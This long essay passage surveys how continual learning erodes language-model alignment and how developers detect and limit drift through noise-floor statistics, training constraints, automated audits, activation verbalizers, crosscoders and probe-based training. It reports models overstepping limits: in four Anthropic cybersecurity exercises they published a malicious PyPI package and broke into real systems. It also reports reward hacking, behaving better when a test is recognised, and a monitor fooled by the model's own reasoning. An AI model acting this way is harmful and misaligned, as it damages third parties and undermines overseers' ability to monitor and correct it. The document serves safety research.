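- *Behaviour without activations.* Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only later.
- *Dispositions without behaviour.* Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. Its answers looked normal when it reasoned first, but were much worse when it answered directly.
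- *Activations without dispositions.* Correct medical advice moved the same model's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added. Yet the correct advice didn't make its answers more self-interested, with or without reasoning.

The last case resembles the benign control with extreme sports, where careful answers also moved the activations a long way. But an update that leaves one disposition alone can still damage another. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on the correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original did.

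### Measuring the noise floor

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an unchanged model gives somewhat different answers on a second run. The *noise floor* is the size of the differences a test reports when nothing has changed. A developer can measure it as follows:

1. Run the unchanged model twice on the same questions and score both sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.
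2. Have the judge, usually another language model, score the same answers twice. This shows how much of the noise comes from the judge.
3. Train two versions on the same data with different random seeds, to see how much the result depends on luck in training.
4. Compare the updated model with the reference model question by question, and call the difference drift only if it exceeds this noise.

Kaplan ran the first check on 40 combinations of model version and settings. On the questions about self-interest, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. When the judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve the test more than improving the judge. Moving the model to a different server could also shift the result by up to about 3 points.

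The noise determines the smallest drift a test can reliably find:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a standard error of 1.1 points, the test can reliably detect a drift of about 3 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Small changes in rare behaviour require large samples. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

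Kaplan argues that a judge's consistent biases cancel out because the same judge scores both versions. This is true when nothing has changed, but a bias can still shrink a real difference. If a judge wrongly rejects one in ten acceptable answers, a fall in the share of acceptable answers from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from 81% to 72%.

### A model that passes only when it reasons

Kaplan's test battery covers self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), acceptance of human oversight, and harmful requests. The first two have 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third has 35 single requests. A model with 70 billion weights labels each answer as aligned or not.

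Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan used LoRA to fine-tune both on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and compared each version with one trained only on correct answers. All versions received the same amount of training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harmful content. The table gives the results for Qwen. The first two columns show the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. The last shows how far the power-seeking reading moved, relative to how far it moved when all the training answers were harmful.

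| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The test could not distinguish the 4.7-point drop from noise. At 75%, a developer who tested the model only with reasoning on would have found no drift, although both the activations and the direct answers had changed a lot. Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, dropping 18.6 points at 75% and 30.6 at 100%.

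A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% version, the drop was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The aligned answers don't seem to have concealed bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect. The drop was also smaller partly because reasoning raised the share of aligned answers in every version, which left less room for differences near the top of the scale.

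Averaging over many dispositions can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions, fully harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

Comparing the updated model with the version trained on correct advice shows the effect of the harmful content, but it misses the 31-point drop in refusals that had already occurred in that version. A developer deciding whether to release an update also needs to compare it with the last tested version.

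### Which dispositions move, and under which training

Most updates contain far less harmful material than Kaplan's. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on ordinary mathematics and programming problems. They measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, power-seeking and instruction following. One set of models learned from written solutions by supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, and another by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The table covers 60 results, one for each model and aspect, averaged over the two subjects:

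| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed safety, factuality and controllability (which includes accepting correction and not seeking power) the most. But 28 results went up and 30 went down, so a large total drift didn't mean that the model had become worse overall. The averages may also hide some drift, since a gain after training on mathematics can cancel a loss after training on programming.

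This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is safer in general. The reinforcement learning runs used learning rates two to four times lower, fewer than half as many training steps, and a small penalty for departing from the original model. Elcock and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much of the drift would recur with another random seed.

To see whether activations followed behaviour, they measured how well a model separates examples of a trait from their opposites:

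separation ratio = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ after training / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ before training

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for the two kinds of example. If the distance between them falls from 10 to 8.7, the ratio is 0.87. Changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven traits tested, with strengths from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlation was positive for some traits and negative for others, so a developer would need behavioural results from earlier runs to know whether a change in the ratio means the model shows more or less of a trait.

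Some behaviour, such as sycophancy, worsened early in training and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model.

### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes inside

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these mismatches. Most of their experiments use an artificial language with known grammar rules, which lets them test separately whether a model uses a rule and whether it can still interpret that rule. They trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

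The two changes seem to have different causes. The behaviour disappears quickly because the new data consistently push the model away from the deleted rules, moving the weights in proportion to the number of steps. The representation disappears slowly because its loss comes from random variation between batches, which partly cancels out. A hundred steps of 0.01 in the same direction move a weight by 1, while a hundred in random directions typically move it by about 0.1. If so, halving the learning rate should double the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruple the time until the representation does. Both predictions fit the experiments.

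The English and French model followed the same pattern. While its representations of French were intact, it recovered the language immediately when French text returned to the training data, but once they were no longer intact, it relearned French much less readily. So a harmful behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed might come back quickly, and a self-updating model's activations still need checking after its behaviour stops visibly changing.

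There is little evidence for larger models. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but only in limited cases. They studied only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data, not reinforcement learning or direct weight edits.

### Could continued learning change a model's goals?

None of these experiments measures a model's goals. The closest is Kaplan's self-interest test, which uses questions about what a model would do in hypothetical situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, argues that an agent that keeps learning after release could come to pursue different goals. The essay describes this risk as much greater if updates are hard to interpret and nothing limits how far the agent can move from its tested version.

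The essay's argument starts from the claim that developers lose control over how training generalises when an agent learns at work. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns at work is trained on whatever its work rewards. The essay compares it to an employee who becomes less honest about time because the firm rewards billable hours. In the experiments, training on bad medical advice made Kaplan's models more self-interested, which supports the idea that narrow training has broad effects. It is less clear how much of this would happen at work. With reasoning off, the drift was detectable when half of the training answers were harmful but not when a quarter were, and ordinary maths and programming data produced gains as well as losses.

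The second premise is that an agent will reflect on its objectives and keep its conclusions. An agent meant to be helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and might adopt a general rule that ranks one above the other. If it stores that rule in its memory or weights, the rule will affect its later work. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether this is likely, and it cites no experiment in which it happened. Kaplan's results are weak evidence against the simplest version of the worry, because reasoning made the model's answers more aligned. But the model reasoned about single questions and did not revise its goals over months.

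The essay also predicts that changes will spread between instances, the separately running copies of a model. If all instances share the same weights, an update reaches them all automatically. It is less certain that changes will spread through shared written memories. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that an instance with long-term ambitions for influence would have a motive to pass them on. It also cites reports of chatbots that persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the chatbots' personas. In one of Kaplan's experiments, Qwen's self-interest score with 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt was within 1 point of its score with correct ones. This suggests exposure to bad examples alone isn't always enough to spread a change, but the examples contained no arguments for adopting new goals.

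The best-supported premise is that learning after safety training can undo it, even when the data are harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on four harmless tasks in succession. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded averaged 36.7% over the four stages, compared with 2.1% for the original model. The effect depends on the training, however. Elcock and colleagues found only small changes under reinforcement learning.

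A developer could repeat some safety training before deploying each new version, as the essay suggests. This works only if the corrections stay effective. Suppose each update adds 4 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, and each correction cuts the resulting rate by 90%. The rate after correction stays below 0.5%. If successive corrections instead cut it by 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the rate reaches 4.7% after the fourth. Corrections might weaken like this if each one removed only the misbehaviour that tests can find.

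Some evidence supports that mechanism. When Beigi and colleagues stopped their model from cheating, it kept the relevant abilities and later resumed cheating much faster. Kaplan describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Neither experiment repeated the cycle of damage and correction several times, so neither shows that corrections get weaker.

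### Limiting drift during training

A developer can also try to prevent drift by constraining the update. One method adds a penalty whenever the updated model's next-token probabilities differ from those of the reference model:

loss = task loss + β · KL(updated model ‖ reference model)

KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In part of Elcock and colleagues' study, a β of 0.5 cut the average drift from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it also reduced some improvements. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty lowered the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 33.5%. Those experiments used LoRA and different tasks, and perhaps a weaker penalty.

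Luo and colleagues instead penalised the distance between the current and original weights. This delayed and sometimes prevented the slow loss of representations, but the quick change in behaviour still occurred. Because the original weights stay fixed, such a penalty discourages small changes from adding up over many updates, unlike a limit on each update.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, constrain weights and activations together. Their reasoning is that a layer's output depends on both its weights and the activations it receives, so holding one layer's weights still doesn't help if earlier layers send it different activations. Their method has two parts:

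- It removes from each weight update the part that would alter a layer's output on a stored set of harmful prompts.
- It penalises changes in the features that a sparse autoencoder links to refusal.

After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, an average of 10.8% of Llama-2-7B's answers were harmful with both constraints, compared with 52.5% without them, and task accuracy was almost the same. Even with the constraints, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the malicious prompts. The method requires full access to the model and a sparse autoencoder, which Peng and colleagues trained on about 100 million tokens. They mainly tested whether models refuse openly harmful requests, so the method may do little to preserve honesty or prevent power-seeking.

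Bach and colleagues filter the training examples instead. They calculate how strongly each example would change the weights, and train on the 20% of each batch closest to the median. This reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5, and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama 3.1. Choosing 20% at random gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so training on less data explains less than half of the benefit. The filter adds 51% to the computation. It often rejects examples that call for a short answer where the model would normally write a long one, so it could make it harder to train a model to give short answers.

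These constraints suit different kinds of self-update. A developer could filter the training texts that a model like SEAL writes for itself, but a direct edit to the weights has no training examples to filter. Peng and colleagues' weight constraint could in principle apply to a direct edit, because it only multiplies the proposed change by a stored matrix. However, they tested it only on fine-tuning.

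## Auditing a model that keeps changing

Constraints on training prevent only the kinds of damage a developer thought to limit, and a probe detects only the property its examples were labelled for. An alignment audit also looks for problems nobody has labelled. For example, while training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. Developers would not have collected examples of this for a probe because they did not expect it.

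An audit's findings describe a single checkpoint. If training resumes the next day, the developer has to decide how far to trust the report.

### How long a finding holds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that when a model learns from its users, its safety evaluations become less reliable over time. Its example is a coding assistant that passed its tests before release. Security researchers discuss software flaws with the assistant, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals often have legitimate reasons, so training on user satisfaction gradually makes it refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a test and behave more carefully during tests. After months of these changes, the original test results no longer describe the model in use. Continuous testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from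 the tests as well.

These scenarios are hypothetical, although the second resembles what Bach and colleagues measured when harmless fine-tuning weakened models' refusals. The term "half-life" may mislead, since it suggests a steady rate of decay. Anthropic measured *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on with a task, at three stages of reinforcement learning in two of its most advanced models. It ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each on every version, and a grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. The approximate averages were:

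| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An early audit of Opus 5 would have been badly out of date by the middle of training, while an early audit of Mythos 5.1 would have stayed roughly right to the end. The content of later training also matters. Anthropic trained two successors from one partly trained version of an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had an average score of about 5.2. The successor trained on more exercises in appropriate behaviour scored about 2.8, and the one Anthropic released scored about 4.1.

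A developer therefore can't reliably predict how long an audit will stay valid without knowing what training will follow. Anthropic chose the training in these runs, but when a model writes its own training data or edits its own weights, the developer knows less in advance and so has less reason to rely on an old audit.

### Automated auditors

Human experts can't question every version of a model that updates often. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool, automates much of the work:

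1. A researcher describes a scenario, such as an accounting assistant that comes across signs of fraud.
2. An *auditor* model plays the user and invents the tools and their outputs, adapting each message to the tested model's last answer.
3. A *judge* model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying conversations.

*AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, which produced about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns, and kept the 50 that the judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Doing this for every version of a model that updates hourly would take more than 7,600 conversations a day.

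After an update, the developer can reuse the scenarios, the auditor and the judge, but has to run all the conversations again. Because the auditor adapts to each answer, two versions never face exactly the same test, so the developer needs to know how much scores vary between repeated audits of the same model before treating a difference as drift. Replacing the auditor or judge with a newer model makes the old scores hard to compare with new ones, unless the developer reruns the audit on the stored reference model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but those were separate releases rather than a stream of small updates.

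A model that recognises a simulated test may behave better than usual. In an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The audits' score on a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from a real transcript, which makes the opening authentic, and lets the auditor continue it for several turns. But if the transcript comes from an earlier version of the model, the current version might never have reached that point by itself.

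### Putting activations into words

Petri records what a model writes and does, but a model can also represent things it never writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates activations into text. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models:

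1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation from the audited model and writes a short description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers measure accuracy by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

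FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

With a variance of 1 and an average error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often contain invented details because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other methods.

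This is how the researchers explained the language switching in Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Tracing a fault in a self-updating model this way would require a record of every text the model trained on, and a direct edit to the weights would leave no texts to search.

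The descriptions can also indicate that a model suspects it is being tested. They suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never said so. But the method is far from complete. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own written reasoning, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

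A developer would like to reuse an autoencoder on the next version, since training one for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions but did not study it carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested it on four open models. For each model they used 20 copies, fine-tuned with LoRA to hint at a secret word without saying it. The table gives the average change in FVE when they applied the original autoencoder to these copies:

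| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Computing the FVE requires no labels, so a developer can run this check after every update. But a developer who used only neutral prompts would have missed most of the drop in FVE on Llama. Heavier training did more damage. The Qwen autoencoder became unusable on a version of the model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

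*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the descriptions reflect the updated weights and don't just repeat the text. On identical prompts containing none of the secret words, unchanged verbalizers named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

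When an autoencoder stops working after a model updates, the developer may not have to train a new one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) keeps an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and trains small adapters that translate other models' activations into a form it can use. A classifier using the resulting descriptions was 85% to 94% accurate on those models, compared with 95% on Qwen. These were separate models, so the method still needs to be tested on a single model before and after updates.

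Reading the descriptions is also slow. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Torrielli and colleagues reduced this by describing only 5% of the positions, which they chose using only the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the reply. On three of their four datasets, this kept about 96% of the success rate they got from describing every position.

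### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor can also examine only what an update changed, an approach researchers call *model diffing*. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that as models grow more complex, this becomes more useful than analysing each new model exhaustively. It cites Anthropic's use of model diffing to track how awareness of being tested emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

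A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two model versions at once. The auditor runs the same text through both versions and joins the two activations into one vector. The crosscoder expresses this vector as a set of shared features, then rebuilds each version's activation with a separate decoder. Training pushes a feature's decoder weights towards zero for any version that doesn't use it. If a feature's decoder vector has a length of 0.9 for the new version and 0.05 for the old one, the update probably introduced the feature. The auditor can look at the texts that activate it.

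*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) extends the crosscoder to a sequence of models, with one decoder for each, so an auditor can follow a feature through many updates. The auditor can reuse the prompts and the old versions' stored activations, but has to train the crosscoder further for each new version.

Two versions of a model represent mostly the same things, so a crosscoder may devote few features to a small update. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests working directly on the difference between the two versions' activations when searching for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that a crosscoder modified to focus on such differences found features that influenced behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned test models, and found no false signal when nothing had changed.

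The natural language autoencoder can describe these differences too. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared it with other methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that bad financial, medical or sporting advice had misaligned. An automated agent used each method to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5:

| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
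| Activation Difference Lens, which reads and amplifies the difference | 3.55 |
| A model trained to answer questions about activations | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each version, without activations | 1.80 |

All three methods that read activations did better than the prompts alone, although five prompts is not many. They could also work with neutral prompts, so the auditor didn't have to guess what would trigger the bad advice. In the secret-word models, the most informative activations often came before the user's prompt began.

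### Resampling from a point in a transcript

When an audit finds a harmful action, the auditor needs to know what led to it and whether it was a fluke. *Resampling* means cutting the transcript off just before the action, running the model from that point many times, and counting how often it acts the same way. The auditor can then change one piece of evidence in the transcript and count again. If a model deletes a file in 40 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 after the auditor adds a note that the file has no backup, the model is responding to the risk.

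In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) caution against rewriting the model's reasoning by hand. They found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with choosing among alternatives the model had written itself. This objection applies less to changing a tool's output, because the model didn't write that text.

A developer can reuse the transcripts, edits and grader to test the next version, and repeat only the runs. But the new version then continues from another model's actions. When Anthropic replayed the moment Mythos 5 committed to a cyberattack, Opus 5 declined to proceed on the next turn every time. But in fresh simulations of similar tasks, where it made every decision itself, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. The two tests measure different things, but a developer who had run only the replay would have been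 too optimistic about Opus 5.

### Anthropic's four incidents

That cyberattack was one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

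Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task.

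The audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. In January 2026, Anthropic had reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Mythos 5 was a harder case because its worst behaviour appeared only in unusual conditions.

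The evaluations did pick up a faint signal. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 with and without early exercises that teach a model to respect limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A developer who ignored all differences within that variation would have made the same choice.

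Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that the internet was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident and the research-model incident, though the research-model one only because the model wrote about the harm. Newer monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment caught the behaviour reliably.

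Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so in its original reasoning in about 1% of cases. Admitting the possibility made little difference to what the model did. In runs resampled from just before it committed to the upload, extra signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

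The activations added little certainty. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Some descriptions of its later answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing such an argument, so they may only have summarised the text. Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive of a mismatch between what the model stated and what it represented internally. The evidence came from a close study of a known incident, and an auditor reading the same descriptions before release would have had even less reason to act on them.

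A first search for incidents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 case from January. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a language model review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. A developer whose model keeps changing should therefore store the transcripts of old versions, because an audit may find harm after the version that caused it is no longer in use.

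### Three audit schedules

A developer who can't fully audit every version has three main options:

| Schedule | Routine work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit at fixed intervals | A full audit of an occasional version | Harm that begins between audits |
| Audit of differences only | A comparison for every update | Faults that the reference model already had |
| Audit triggered by a monitor | Quick readings for every update | Changes that the monitor doesn't detect |

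Suppose a developer starts a full audit every 30 days and each audit takes 7 days. If a harmful update arrives the day after an audit starts, the developer won't learn of it for 36 days. The average delay is about 22 days, half the interval plus the length of the audit. Audits may never detect a problem that appears and disappears between them. Auditing more often shortens the delay but can't make up for scenarios the audit doesn't test.

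Auditing only the differences is quicker, but the result depends on the reference model. Suppose each update lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 1 percentage point, and the test can detect only drops of at least 3 points. If the developer compares each version with the previous one, the rate can fall 20 points over 20 updates without being detected. Comparing with a fixed version would reveal the drop after the third update. Neither comparison would expose a fault that the fixed version already had. Since earlier Claude models had shown milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, an auditor looking only for new traits in Mythos 5 could have overlooked both.

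A triggered audit can start within hours of a harmful update if the monitor responds to it, but a plausible monitor can fail to respond. In Anthropic's data, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 between the early and late stages of Opus 5's reinforcement learning, while the share of training episodes that a classifier flagged for milder biased reasoning stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. A developer who waited for that share to move would not have ordered an audit, even though the model's behaviour had changed a lot. The change was an improvement in this case, but a deterioration could have gone unnoticed in the same way. A stale probe could also fail to trigger an audit.

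The schedules work better together. An alert from the monitor can bring the next full audit forward, but a lack of alerts shouldn't postpone it. Comparisons between audits should use both the last fully audited version and an older fixed one. Each full audit also needs some new scenarios, because repeating Anthropic's original set more often would probably not have exposed what Mythos 5 did.

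## Monitors that feed into training, and monitors kept out of it

When an audit or a probe shows that an update has made a model more harmful, a developer can discard the update or try to train the harm away. Training it away often means using the monitor's result in training, which affects how much anyone can trust that monitor afterwards.

### Four ways to use a monitor's result

| Arrangement | What the developer does with the result |
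|---|---|
| Reporting | Shows it to people and keeps it out of the training run |
| Filtering | Removes the training data or environments that the monitor flags |
| Reward | Lowers the reward for responses with a high score |
| Gradient | Calculates how each weight affects the score, and moves the weights to lower it |

OpenAI describes a monitor that read the written reasoning, actions and answers of a model learning to write code, and reported what it detected. During training the model learned two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments, and each caused a large spike in detections. If a developer removes the environments behind such a spike, the monitor is being used to filter training as well as to report on it.

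The difference between reward and gradient is easiest to see in the mathematics. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the effect of a penalty on the monitor's score into two terms. In simplified form:

weight change ∝ −[ score · ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ score ]

Using the score as a reward gives only the first term, which makes high-scoring responses less likely. Following the gradient through the probe adds the second, which lowers a response's score even if its text stays the same. If a response scores 0.9, the first term makes the model write it less often, while the second might lower its score to 0.4.

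Training a model against its own monitor can make the monitor uninformative, because training favours any change that lowers the monitor's score, whether or not the model's behaviour improves.

### The case for training on activations

Because of this risk, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Libon and colleagues (2026) make the main argument for such training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Demonstrations, preferences and ordinary rewards evaluate only what a model writes, so a capable model could satisfy them without acquiring the intended behaviour. Superficial compliance might be harder if training also evaluated the model's activations.

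Some faults are also hard to remove by correcting the data. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. In their training set, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a common treatment, and no other patient had one. The classifier could therefore match the labels by detecting the drain instead of the disease. Accuracy in the group of patients classified least accurately was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalising the classifier's dependence on a "drain" direction in its activations closed most of the gap.

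Their sycophancy experiment is closer to the problem of a changing language model. During preference training (DPO), OLMo 3 becomes more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects. Yet a language model used to check the training pairs flagged sycophancy in less than 1% of them, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Using a probe to filter out 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Penalising how much the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training, while preserving the benchmark gains from that training. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion weights.

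A penalty on dependence still lets the model represent sycophancy, so it need not destroy the information a monitor uses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe still separated the cases perfectly.

### Probe-guided fine-tuning

Libon and colleagues tested the gradient arrangement directly, with probes as the only signal about harm or dishonesty. Each training step works as follows:

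1. The model writes answers to a mixture of prompts.
2. One or more probes score the activations for every token of those answers.
3. The training program adjusts a LoRA correction to move the scores towards the harmless or honest side.
4. Depending on the experiment, the researchers leave the probes *frozen*, *continuously update* them from their current settings, or *refit* them from scratch.

The objective combines the probe scores with a penalty for changing ordinary answers:

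loss = probe loss + β · KL(original model ‖ updated model)

With a single probe, the probe loss for one token is max(0, 1 + z), where a positive z indicates harm. A token with z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one with z = −1.2 adds nothing, because the loss is zero once z is at or below −1. The researchers calculate the KL penalty only on harmless instructions, so it doesn't restrict changes to the model's harmful answers. They set β to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

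For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The harmfulness results depended on whether the probe kept up with the model. The last two columns give the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted after training against a single linear probe:

| Probe used in training | Harmful answers after training | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
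|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Remained common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Much less harmful | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | Similar to continuous updating | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had shifted relative to the old probe, a problem that resetting or refitting the probe is meant to fix. A developer who checked only that probe would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

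Libon and colleagues needed no new labels to update the probes, because they ran the current model on the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts each time.

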